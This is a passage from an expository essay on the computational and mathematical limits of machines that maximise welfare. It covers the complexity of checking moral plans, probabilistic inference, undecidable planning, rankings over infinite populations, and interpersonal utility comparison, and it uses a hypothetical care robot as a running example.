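Planning can be harder still, because the shortest plan may be too long to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The class PSPACE allows for such long plans because it contains the yes/no questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for everything in PSPACE, including all of NP.

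In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel proved that checking whether a single plan satisfies their utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete. The principle permits a plan if its final state is at least as good as any other state the agent could reach. They judge whole plans because judging each action separately would forbid a temporary loss of welfare even when it is needed for a large gain later. Only the final state counts, so if harm along the way matters, the programmer has to record it as a fact that remains true to the end of the plan.

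They illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The model has four variables: the position of the tram, the position of the lever, whether the man on the side track is alive and whether the five are alive. The bystander has one action, pulling the lever. At time 1 the tram moves by itself onto the track the lever selects, and at time 2 it hits whoever is there. The man counts as +1 if alive and −1 if dead, and the five together count as +5 or −5. Pulling the lever leads to a final state worth −1 + 5 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4, so pulling is permissible and doing nothing is not.

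Two reachable states are easy to compare, but the theorem covers planning problems in general, where the number of reachable states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Its proof has two parts.

Polynomial memory is enough to do the check. To show that a plan is not the best, a program can guess a better state and then guess actions one by one until it gets there. It only needs to remember the state it is in, however many steps it takes. (A standard theorem turns a program that guesses into one that doesn't, using only polynomially more memory.)

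The other half shows that the check is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add two facts, g₁ and g₂, which start out false and are worth 1 each if they become true. Everything else is worth 0. They also add two actions. One makes g₁ true and can be taken at any time. The other makes g₂ true but can be taken only after the agent has achieved the goal of the original problem. The plan that only makes g₁ true ends in a state worth 1, and a state worth 2 is reachable exactly when some plan achieves the original goal. A program that could check the one-step plan could therefore also determine whether the original problem has a solution, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

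For the care robot, g₁ might be saying good night to Ada, and g₂ might be giving Ben medicine from a locked cupboard. Saying good night and doing nothing more is permissible only if no sequence of actions, however long, would open the cupboard.

Checking that a plan is the best one is therefore no easier here than finding the best plan, because the check involves all the alternatives as well. Checking whether a set of tasks for the robot's shift reaches 100 units is quick because it involves only the tasks in that set.

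### Duties are quicker to check

Lindner and colleagues compared the welfare rule with five other principles. They also modelled a second dilemma, in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. The final states have the same values as before, 4 for pushing and −4 for doing nothing.

| A plan is permissible if… | Pull the lever | Push the man | Cost of checking |
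|---|---|---|---|
| no action in it is bad in itself (duty) | yes | no | linear |
| no reachable state is better (welfare) | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| skipping parts of it would not avoid any of the harm | no | no | co-NP-complete |
| no other plan would avoid any of the harm (Asimov) | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| none of the harm is a means to the goal | yes | no | co-NP-complete |
| it meets the conditions of double effect | yes | no | co-NP-complete |

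The principle of double effect permits a plan only if its actions are not bad in themselves, the agent aims at something good and nothing bad, no harm serves as a means, and the final state has positive value. A problem is co-NP-complete if the same problem with its yes and no answers swapped is NP-complete. For the third principle in the table, one set of actions whose removal avoids a harm proves that a plan is forbidden, and such a set is easy to check. But finding one may require searching every subset of the plan's actions, and a plan of 20 actions has about a million subsets.

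The duty check is fast because the program reads one label per action and checks whether it is negative. The modellers had already made the difficult moral judgment when they assigned pushing a value of −1 in itself, which forbids it, and pulling a value of 0, which allows it.

The duty check also applies only to a plan that somebody already has. Finding a plan that achieves a goal without forbidden actions is still a planning problem, which is PSPACE-complete even when every action is allowed. A robot with this kind of duty can always do nothing, because doing nothing contains no bad action and so passes the check. A welfare-maximising robot may do nothing only if no reachable state is better, and checking that is again computationally hard. Duties of this kind therefore save time, which is one of the reasons for giving machines rules, but only because they require less of the machine.

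In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) had found, by contrast, that consequentialism and deontology fall into equivalent complexity classes, and that hedonism is less complex than either. Reynolds defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each theory and analysed the time needed to meet it. On this analysis, a programmer would not significantly reduce the computation by switching from welfare to duties.

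The two results concern different formal problems, so they can both be correct. How hard a duty is to check depends on what it refers to. "Never push anyone" refers only to the action. Asimov's law, that a robot must neither cause harm nor allow it through inaction, also sounds like a duty, but it refers to every alternative plan, and Lindner and colleagues proved that it is as hard to check as the welfare rule. Comparing "consequentialism" with "deontology" therefore means little until someone has stated both as exact problems.

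### The cost of prediction

So far we have assumed that the consequences of each plan are given. Suppose instead that the care robot has to estimate how likely Ada is to fall tonight, and that this depends on 30 yes/no factors, such as whether the floor is wet, whether the lamp works and whether she has taken a sleeping pill. These factors can combine in about a billion ways. A Bayesian network avoids listing every combination by recording only which factors directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. If the factors form a chain, in which each one depends only on the one before, a program can calculate the probability by working along the chain in about 30 × 2² = 120 steps.

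Other networks are much harder. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. This is because a network can represent a logical formula. If 30 of the factors are fair coin tosses, the network can combine them into a formula whose truth depends only on how the coins land. The probability that the formula is true is above zero exactly when some combination of heads and tails makes it true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved to be NP-complete.

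Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is NP-hard as well, if the program has to account for observations. Without observations, simulation works well. If the robot simulates 10,000 nights and counts the falls, its estimate will usually be within about one percentage point of the probability the network implies. With observations, it has to discard every simulated night that doesn't match them, and if they are unusual, there may be almost none left.

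Simulation also tends to miss rare disasters. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance would probably not occur in any of the 10,000 simulated nights, so the robot would estimate its probability as zero. Yet if the accident harmed enough people, it could outweigh everything else in the expected welfare calculation.

If the robot can always see what situation it is in, it can plan backwards from the last step. With 100 possible situations, three actions and ten steps, this takes about 10 × 100 × 3 × 100 = 300,000 multiplications. If it can't always see what situation it is in, its plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations. Suppose Ada either answers or doesn't at each step. A three-step plan then has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points, and with three actions at each there are 3⁷ = 2,187 plans. Five steps give 31 decision points and about 6 × 10¹⁴ plans, and ten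 steps give around 10⁴⁸⁸ plans.

Better methods than listing every plan exist, but in 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is no larger than the number of situations. With no limit on the number of steps, some versions of the problem can't be solved by any program. Abel and colleagues' agent had to solve this kind of planning problem to decide whether to ask before acting, which helps to explain why they tried the agent on toy dilemmas.

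### Sharing out goods

A machine that distributes goods also has many options to search, since 20 items can be divided among five people in 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways. If each item is worth the same to a person whatever else they receive, the machine can give every item to whoever gains most from it, which takes only 100 valuations. But a second blanket usually does less good than the first. When an item's value can fall in this way, finding the division with the most total welfare is NP-hard.

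A fast method still guarantees at least half of the maximum total. Benny Lehmann, Daniel Lehmann and Noam Nisan proved in 2001 that a machine can do this by going through the items one at a time and giving each to the person who gains most from it at that point.

Suppose the care home has a heater and a blanket. Ada gains 10 from either, but nothing more from having both. Ben gains 9 from the heater and nothing from the blanket. If the machine allocates the heater first, it gives the heater to Ada, because she gains more from it than Ben. The blanket then adds nothing for anyone, so the total is 10. Giving Ben the heater and Ada the blanket would give a total of 19. The method therefore achieves 53% of the maximum, just above what the theorem guarantees.

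In 2008, Jan Vondrák found a method that guarantees about 63% of the maximum welfare on average (exactly 1 − 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718). Vahab Mirrokni, Michael Schapira and Vondrák proved in the same year that guaranteeing a larger share takes an exponential number of questions if the values come from an oracle.

These guarantees apply when an extra item never makes anyone worse off, and they measure gains from a starting point at which nobody has anything. The starting point affects how good an approximation appears. If the best distribution of a medicine would save all of 100 patients, a method that guarantees half the maximum might save only 50. That is half the best result when measured in lives saved, but it means 50 deaths where the best distribution would have had none. Under the welfare rule, any choice that falls short of the maximum is wrong, even if the machine used the best procedure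 that anyone could have run in the time.

### What the worst case leaves open

Results such as NP-hardness concern the worst case. If P and NP are different, no program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but the instances that a machine has to solve in practice may be easy. Programs for the satisfiability problem routinely solve formulas from industry with more than a million variables, because those formulas have structure that the programs can use.

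The results also describe how computation grows with the size of the problem, so they may matter little for a problem that stays small. A robot with four possible actions has at most 64 ordered plans, which it can easily check. A polynomial-time program can still be slow. One that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs more than 10³⁰ steps when n is 2.

Stenseke mentions several of these qualifications but still writes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". His results on planning and inference support a weaker claim. A slow program can always find the best plan in a finite set with known values, but if P and NP are different, no program can quickly find the best plan in every case. The same limit applies to people, unless brains can do something that computers can't, so it is no reason to think that a machine would choose worse than a person.

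It does count against the second half of Della Foresta's first claim, that a program can find the best option in time to act on it. A program can do this for a short list of actions. For plans, it depends on the structure of the problem, and a program that finds a good plan quickly may not be able to check quickly whether that plan is the best.

### The refuted hypothesis

An unexpected mathematical result about 3-SAT changed part of this picture in October 2026. In 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability, the formula is a list of conditions with three parts each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable, in the sense that there is a constant c above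 zero such that every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, no program solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, but one might still solve it in 2^√n steps, which for large n is more than any polynomial but far fewer than 2^(cn).

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, explains that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in roughly 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)) time. The fraction log log n / √(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero, so for large enough n the exponent is below cn for any fixed c > 0. The proof is computer-checked. Anthropic had found a refutation separately. According to its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of its internal models discovered the core algorithm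 on 16 October with no human input. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass also had an elementary 18-page proof by late November.

The new algorithm won't speed up computation in practice, because the fraction shrinks very slowly. If we ignore constant factors and take logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 at 65,536 variables and still 0.97 at a million. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the algorithm's details that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

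The algorithm's importance is theoretical, and even in theory it leaves most of the results above unchanged. NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness results rest on translations between problems, and those translations remain valid. P versus NP is also still open. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, were still reporting on what would happen if AI solved it. Nor does the algorithm speed up every NP-complete problem. According to Computational Complexity, it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, a close relative of the robot's shift problem, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

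Results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem takes at least so long" have lost their support. One such result was that finding the largest group of people who all get on with one another takes time exponential in the number of people. That may still be true, but it now needs a different argument.

The same goes for a conclusion one could have drawn from Lindner and colleagues. They proved that the do-no-harm check is hard by turning a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m conditions into a plan with n + m + 2 actions. Together with the hypothesis and a standard method for reducing the number of conditions, this reduction would have implied that the check takes time exponential in the length of the plan. They themselves proved only that the check is co-NP-complete, and that result still stands.

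The refutation also seems to weaken one argument that P and NP are different, which is that many people had looked for fast algorithms without finding any. The same argument had supported the hypothesis, which most experts also believed. But Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, a far more sweeping result, and that the hypothesis never had comparable support. The post suggests replacing the hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some c between 0 and 1, no program solves 3-SAT in 2^(nᶜ) steps. The new algorithm is far from refuting this weaker hypothesis.

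More recent evidence points towards hardness. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the classes VP and VNP are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a central algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP are different. Researchers had seen it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s, but it doesn't settle whether P and NP are different.

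None of this changes the number of oracle queries an agent needs. An algorithm for 3-SAT can exploit the structure of the formula, but an oracle returns only one number for each plan. With 60 actions whose combined effects could be anything, the agent still has to query all 2⁶⁰ − 1 plans.

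## Are there comparisons that no program can make?

Querying an oracle about 2⁶⁰ − 1 plans would take decades, but the program would eventually finish. For some yes/no questions, though, no program gives the correct answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Computer scientists call these questions undecidable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

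Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

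### Welfare totals with endless digits

The care robot's welfare numbers were whole numbers, but welfare numbers don't have to be. Economists often measure welfare by the logarithm of income, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and most logarithms have endless decimals. Suppose one option would give Ada an income of 9 and Ben an income of 1, and another would give them 3 each. The totals, ln 9 + ln 1 and ln 3 + ln 3, are equal, and both begin 2.19722. A program that compares them digit by digit never stops, because it never finds a difference and no finite number of matching digits proves that the totals are equal.

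If the totals differ, the program can detect this by approximating each total to within 0.1, then 0.01, and so on, until the approximations differ by more than twice the maximum error. For example, if the approximations are 5.03 and 5.06, each with an error of at most 0.01, then the first total is at most 5.04 and the second is at least 5.05. But if the totals are equal, the approximations never differ by that much.

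Algebra settles the tie between Ada and Ben's options, since both totals equal ln 9. But no method settles every tie, or even reliably picks a best option when a tie is possible. Suppose a program gets exactly 5 for both options A and B at every level of precision. If it always makes a choice, it must stop at some precision, say an error of 10⁻⁴⁰, and pick one option, say A. The same approximations are also consistent with A being worth 5 and B being worth 5 + 10⁻⁴¹, so the program would pick A in that case too, even though B is better.

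Even a chooser that can read the code that produces the approximations fails on some pairs of options. Turing's trick works again, with a program Q that runs the chooser on two options and stops once the chooser picks one. Both options are worth 5, but if Q stops after t steps, the rejected option gains a bonus of 2⁻ᵗ. Anyone can approximate these values by running Q for a while, because the longer Q runs without stopping, the smaller any bonus must be. The chooser therefore either picks the worse option or never picks one, and it fails in both cases.

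A program can always find an option within a chosen margin of the best. A care robot that misses the maximum by only 0.01, for example, has hardly wronged anyone. To get within that margin, the program approximates every total with an error of at most 0.005 and takes the option with the largest approximation. That approximation may be up to 0.005 too high, and the best option's may be up to 0.005 too low, so the chosen option falls short by at most 0.01.

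A program can also compare exactly if every input is a fraction of whole numbers, which includes digital sensor readings and the numbers that computers ordinarily store. Sums and products of fractions are fractions, so expected welfare is one too. To compare 3/7 with 5/12, the program cross-multiplies. Since 3 × 12 = 36 is greater than 5 × 7 = 35, 3/7 is larger. This takes a finite number of steps even when the fractions are equal.

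### Planning without a deadline

Even if all the numbers are fractions, there are comparisons no program can make when plans can be of any length. Suppose the care robot's sensors have failed. It knows how likely each action is to change one situation into another, but it can't see which situation it is in. No program can work out, in every case like this, whether some sequence of actions gives Ada more than a given chance of ending up safe.

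Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that questions like this are undecidable. Their results also cover agents that receive incomplete information as they act, which answered a question Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open in 1987.

Even simple robots face this limit. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proved that seven situations and six actions are enough for this limit to apply, even when every probability of moving between situations is fixed in advance and only the robot's starting beliefs about its situation vary. No program can tell, for all starting beliefs, whether some plan has more than a one-in-seven chance of success.

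The proof turns a word puzzle into a planning problem. Each kind of card in the puzzle has one word on top and another underneath. The player lays cards in a row, using as many copies of each as they like, and tries to make the top and bottom rows spell the same thing. For example, a card with "a" above "ab", followed by one with "bc" above "c", spells "abc" in both rows. No program can tell, for every set of cards, whether the puzzle has a solution. Rote makes the robot's actions correspond to laying cards, and encodes the top and bottom rows as two decimals. The further apart the decimals are, the lower the robot's chance of success, and Rote sets the numbers so that the chance exceeds one in seven only if the rows match.

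The robot can still find a plan that beats the threshold if one exists. It can work through all the plans with one action, then all those with two, and so on, calculating each plan's chance of success exactly. If no plan beats the threshold, the search never ends, unless plans have a maximum length. The theorems also don't rule out that a person or a program could settle the question for many particular robots.

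Madani and colleagues' results also apply to approximate answers when later steps count as much as earlier ones. No program can always distinguish a problem in which some plan succeeds at least 99% of the time from one in which every plan succeeds at most 1% of the time. If each step counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, distant steps add too little to matter. The robot can then find a plan within any chosen margin of the best by looking a finite number of steps ahead, but it is still undecidable whether some plan reaches an exact threshold.

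### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a much broader conclusion from Turing's theorem. His argument concerns machines that infer their moral principles from data about human behaviour. His example is a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After the drone decides to strike an airbase, civilians gather beside the target. The drone has to reconsider, and if its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike by default.

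Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision. He argues that the halting problem makes such a checker impossible, so nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide. He thinks an agent without this guarantee is not a moral agent.

Turing's theorem rules out a single checker that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove that some programs always halt, such as the one that adds up the care robot's table. Many learned systems are also certain to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of multiplications for an input of a given size, so it always produces an output. Passamonti treats the obscurity of learned principles as a reason to doubt that the machine will finish, but such a network will finish even if nobody understands what it has learned.

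A time limit makes the checker possible too. To find out whether the drone's program will decide within a billion steps, the checker can run a copy for a billion steps and see whether it decides. This limited question is the relevant one, because Passamonti requires a moral agent to decide "within the required time constraints". Engineers could also program the drone to abort if it runs out of time. Passamonti might reply that a drone that aborts on a timer hasn't made a moral decision, but that objection is about what counts as deciding, and the halting problem has no bearing on it.

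Passamonti also assumes that a human operator in the drone's position would always reach a decision. But people sometimes freeze, and if brains can't do anything that computers can't, no general checker could predict when they will. He concedes that the drone may be able to make many of its decisions, and he leaves open whether the argument applies to machines that follow explicit principles. A machine programmed with the welfare rule follows an explicit principle, so even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't refute Della Foresta's proposal.

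The halting problem limits a welfare-maximising machine that has to predict what other programs will do over unlimited time. Suppose someone asks the care robot to start an unfamiliar program that will unlock the medicine cupboard if it ever finishes. Whether starting it is safe may depend on whether it halts, and no robot can work that out for every program. But a robot can, at least in principle, work out whether the cupboard will open tonight, because the program can take only a limited number of steps before morning.

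### Infinitely many people

If there is no last generation, the welfare formula has infinitely many terms and can give an infinite total for every option. One unit of welfare for each generation and two units for each generation both add up to infinity, though everyone is better off in the second case. Economists therefore look for ways to rank whole streams of welfare, with one entry for each person or generation. Consider these two:

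x = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

y = 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The only difference is that the second person has 1 in y instead of 0. By the strong Pareto principle, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement, so y is better than x. But y is also a rearrangement of x. The first entry of x stays where it is, the 1s in positions 3, 5, 7, 9, … move to positions 2, 3, 5, 7, …, and the 0s in positions 2, 4, 6, … move to positions 4, 6, 8, …. This uses every entry of x exactly once and produces y. Full anonymity requires any rearrangement of x to be exactly as good as x, which contradicts the Pareto principle. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit this result to Luc Van Liedekerke, who published it in 1995. The conflict can't arise in a finite population, because changing a 0 to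 a 1 changes the number of 1s, which rearrangement can't do.

Finite anonymity is weaker, requiring a rearrangement to be equally good only if finitely many people change places. No such rearrangement turns x into y, so the contradiction disappears. But in 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no value function satisfies both finite anonymity and the strong Pareto principle, even if everyone's welfare is either 0 or 1.

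Their proof shows that such a function would lead to a contradiction. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a numbered list. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream in which person k has 1 if the kth fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Changing one 0 to a 1 makes a slightly better stream, which must have a higher value, so there is a gap between the two values. The same holds for any larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so the worse stream for s is better than the better stream for r, after at most one swap of two people's places, which impartiality says can't change a stream's value. The gaps for r and s therefore don't overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are fewer.

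A ranking can exist without a value function, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking satisfies both principles. He started with the comparisons that the principles settle, in which one stream is better for someone and worse for nobody after finitely many people change places. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A theorem from 1930 guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all the settled comparisons. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices can be made at once, even without a rule for making them.

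Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that something like the axiom of choice is unavoidable. Any complete ranking that satisfies both principles is so irregular that, for two streams drawn at random, there is no well-defined probability that the first ranks at least as high as the second. Robert Solovay had shown in 1970 that the standard axioms can't prove that such irregular sets exist if they include only a weak version of the axiom of choice. Even with the full axiom, nobody can prove that an explicitly defined set is irregular in this way. So even if someone explicitly defined such a ranking, they could never prove from the standard axioms that it was complete and satisfied both principles.

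Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method, for streams of 0s and 1s. The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared this kind of existence proof to announcing that there is a treasure without saying where, and Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever find it.

Another of Zame's theorems, which implied that almost all pairs of streams must tie in any such ranking, was wrong. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen proved that a ranking with almost no ties exists. Their ranking also depends on the axiom of choice, and the results about irregularity and explicit definitions still hold.

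A programmer can't implement a ranking that nobody can specify. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) concludes that an explicit ranking of such streams can have at most two of completeness, anonymity and the Pareto principle. Economists most often give up anonymity, by discounting the welfare of later generations.

Goodman and Lederman give up completeness. They rely on the principle that a comparison between two streams should stay the same if everyone changes places in the same way in both. Amanda Askell proved in 2018 that no complete ranking satisfies both this principle and the strong Pareto principle. Swapping neighbours turns 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, … and vice versa, so neither can be better, and a complete ranking would have to make them tie. Removing the first 1 from 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which would also have to tie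 with 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because another rearrangement exchanges those two streams. The stream with the missing 1 would then be as good as the original, which violates the Pareto principle.

Their partial ranking compares two streams by adding up the differences between them, person by person. The differences between x and y are 0, 1, 0, 0, …, so y is better by 1. If the result depends on the order of addition, the streams remain unranked. When a choice affects only finitely many people, the ranking gives the same answer as the ordinary welfare rule, however many other people exist.

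Another way to get an explicit rule is to weaken the Pareto principle. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, October 2026) describes an explicit value function that treats all rearrangements of a stream as equally good. The function is guaranteed to assign a higher value to an improvement only if no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. It also works only for some sets of welfare levels, which include the whole numbers from 0 up but not the set of all positive and negative whole numbers. With levels from 0 up, the function favours the stream with fewer generations at 0. If both streams have the same finite number of generations at 0, it compares how many are at 1, then at 2, and so on.

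The function has a serious drawback, because once infinitely many people are at 0, everyone else's welfare makes no difference to its value. It gives x and y the same value as 0, 0, 0, 0, …, in which nobody has any welfare.

### With finite data and a finite horizon

Given enough time, a care robot can make every comparison that the welfare rule requires if it calculates with fractions, counts finitely many people and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Its designers are most likely to overlook the last condition, because an instruction such as "keep Ada safe" has no end date.

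Setting a limit brings back the problem of slow computation. It also changes the question, because a plan that would make Ada safe on step 21 no longer counts if the limit is 20 steps.

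## Whose welfare counts, and can it be put on one scale?

Before a care robot can add up welfare, somebody has to give it a list of the beings who count, a measure of how well each one's life goes, and a unit that is the same for all of them. The table for Ada, Ben and the nurse relied on assumptions about all three. It left out everyone else in the building, including any animals, and treated one point for Ada as the same amount of welfare as one point for Ben. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, trace many of the difficulties in this kind of reasoning to the definitions of "everyone" and "utility". They add that computer scientists often sum utilities without considering other ideas of social good.

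### Pleasure, preferences and objective goods

If welfare is pleasure, the robot needs to know how people feel. It could ask Ada to rate each day from 0 to 10, and her answers would show which days she enjoyed more. But if Ada says 7 and Ben says 5, she may be happier than Ben or just more generous with her ratings. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit. This works only if a barely noticeable increase is the same size in every mind, which nobody knows how to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes pleasure as harder to compare than the alternatives, because each person experiences only their own.

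If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the robot can learn about it from what people choose and what they say they want. But many preferences are about the world outside the person. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied if its content comes true, whether or not the person finds out. If Ada wants her sister in another country to recover, the sister's recovery raises Ada's score even if Ada never hears about it. The robot would therefore have to follow events far from the care home. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. After years of poor care, Ben may ask for very little and be easy to satisfy, while a resident with expensive tastes stays dissatisfied in a much better room.

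Objective goods, such as health, mobility and friendship, are easier to observe from outside. Health economists use a measure of this kind, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. A treatment that raises someone's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years adds 2 QALYs. Patients are easy to compare because the economists stipulated that a QALY has the same value for everyone. The robot would still need weights for trading one good against another, and it might prolong Ada's life by keeping her on a diet she hates.

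### The same needs in different units

The choice of unit can determine which option the robot chooses. The table below shows the totals for the care robot's three options with the original numbers, with Ben's numbers doubled and with Ada's tripled.

| Option | Original total | Ben's numbers doubled | Ada's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to Ada | 2 | −2 | 14 |
| Attend to Ben | 4 | 9 | 2 |
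| Call the nurse | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The robot calls the nurse in the first case, goes to Ben in the second and goes to Ada in the third. Yet doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change how he ranks the options, and the gap between his best and middle options is still two-sevenths of the gap between his middle and worst. Without some standard for comparing Ben's gains with Ada's, all three columns describe the same people equally well, so adding up the numbers can't determine which option the robot should choose.

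Tripling Ada's numbers is the same calculation the robot made earlier, when her family paid it to favour her. So nobody can tell from the arithmetic alone whether a program is biased towards Ada or just measures her welfare in smaller units.

One remedy is to give everyone the same scale, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Attending to Ada then scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, attending to Ben also scores 2, and calling the nurse scores 4/7 + 7/9 + 0 ≈ 1.35. Calling the nurse had the highest total before rescaling and now has the lowest, because the nurse's slight loss of sleep counts as much as the difference between Ada's best and worst outcomes. A scale that runs from the worst life each person could have to the best would fix this, since a night's sleep is a tiny part of that range. But using it assumes that everyone's best possible life is equally good for them.

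But rough comparisons are often enough. With Ada's and the nurse's numbers unchanged, the robot calls the nurse for any weight on Ben between about 0.57 and 1.5, so it doesn't need to know exactly how much Ben's point is worth relative to Ada's. Amartya Sen developed this idea of partial comparability in 1970. It doesn't always produce an answer, but people rely on something like it whenever they treat a patient with chest pain before replacing another patient's cold tea.

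### When the machine has only rankings

Suppose the robot asks everyone to rank the options instead of trying to measure welfare. Ada and Ben each put their own visit first, calling the nurse second and a visit to the other patient last. The nurse least wants to be called and doesn't mind which patient the robot visits. If the robot takes majority votes on pairs of options, calling the nurse loses by two votes to one against either alternative, and the nurse's vote to stay asleep counts as much as the vote of a patient with far more at stake.

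Other voting methods have other problems. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into an overall ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
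- There is nobody whose strict preferences always become the overall ones.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting violates the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, in which three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no option is best.

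Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen later showed that it doesn't help to know how large each person's gains and losses are on that person's own scale. The numbers have to be comparable between people, and different rules require different comparisons. A robot that helps the worst-off person only has to compare people's levels of welfare, whereas one that follows the welfare rule only has to compare their gains and losses. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't refute the welfare rule, but it does mean that a substitute using only rankings can't be expected to behave as well.

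### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if welfare is comparable, it isn't obvious that a machine should add it up. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told people to sum welfare but gave no argument for doing so. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply one in 1955.

His argument uses a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for measuring preferences with gambles. Ada's best option gets a utility of 1 and her worst gets 0. If she is indifferent between having the robot call the nurse and a gamble with a 4/7 chance of her best option and a 3/7 chance of her worst, then calling the nurse has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 4/7 for her.

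Harsanyi's theorem has three premises about lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. The first is that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall follows the axioms of expected utility, so it ranks them by the average of some number attached to the outcomes. The second is that the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual also follows these axioms. The third is the strong Pareto principle applied to lotteries, plus the condition that lotteries equally good for everyone are equally good overall. Together, these premises imply that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities.

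The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give each person the same expected utility. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the overall value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of the two lotteries, by the first premise. Each person's expected utility is also halfway between what the two lotteries give them, by the second. With a biased coin, both are averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. The only functions that preserve these averages for every pair of lotteries and every coin are weighted sums of the individual expected utilities plus a constant. The third premise also makes all the weights positive.

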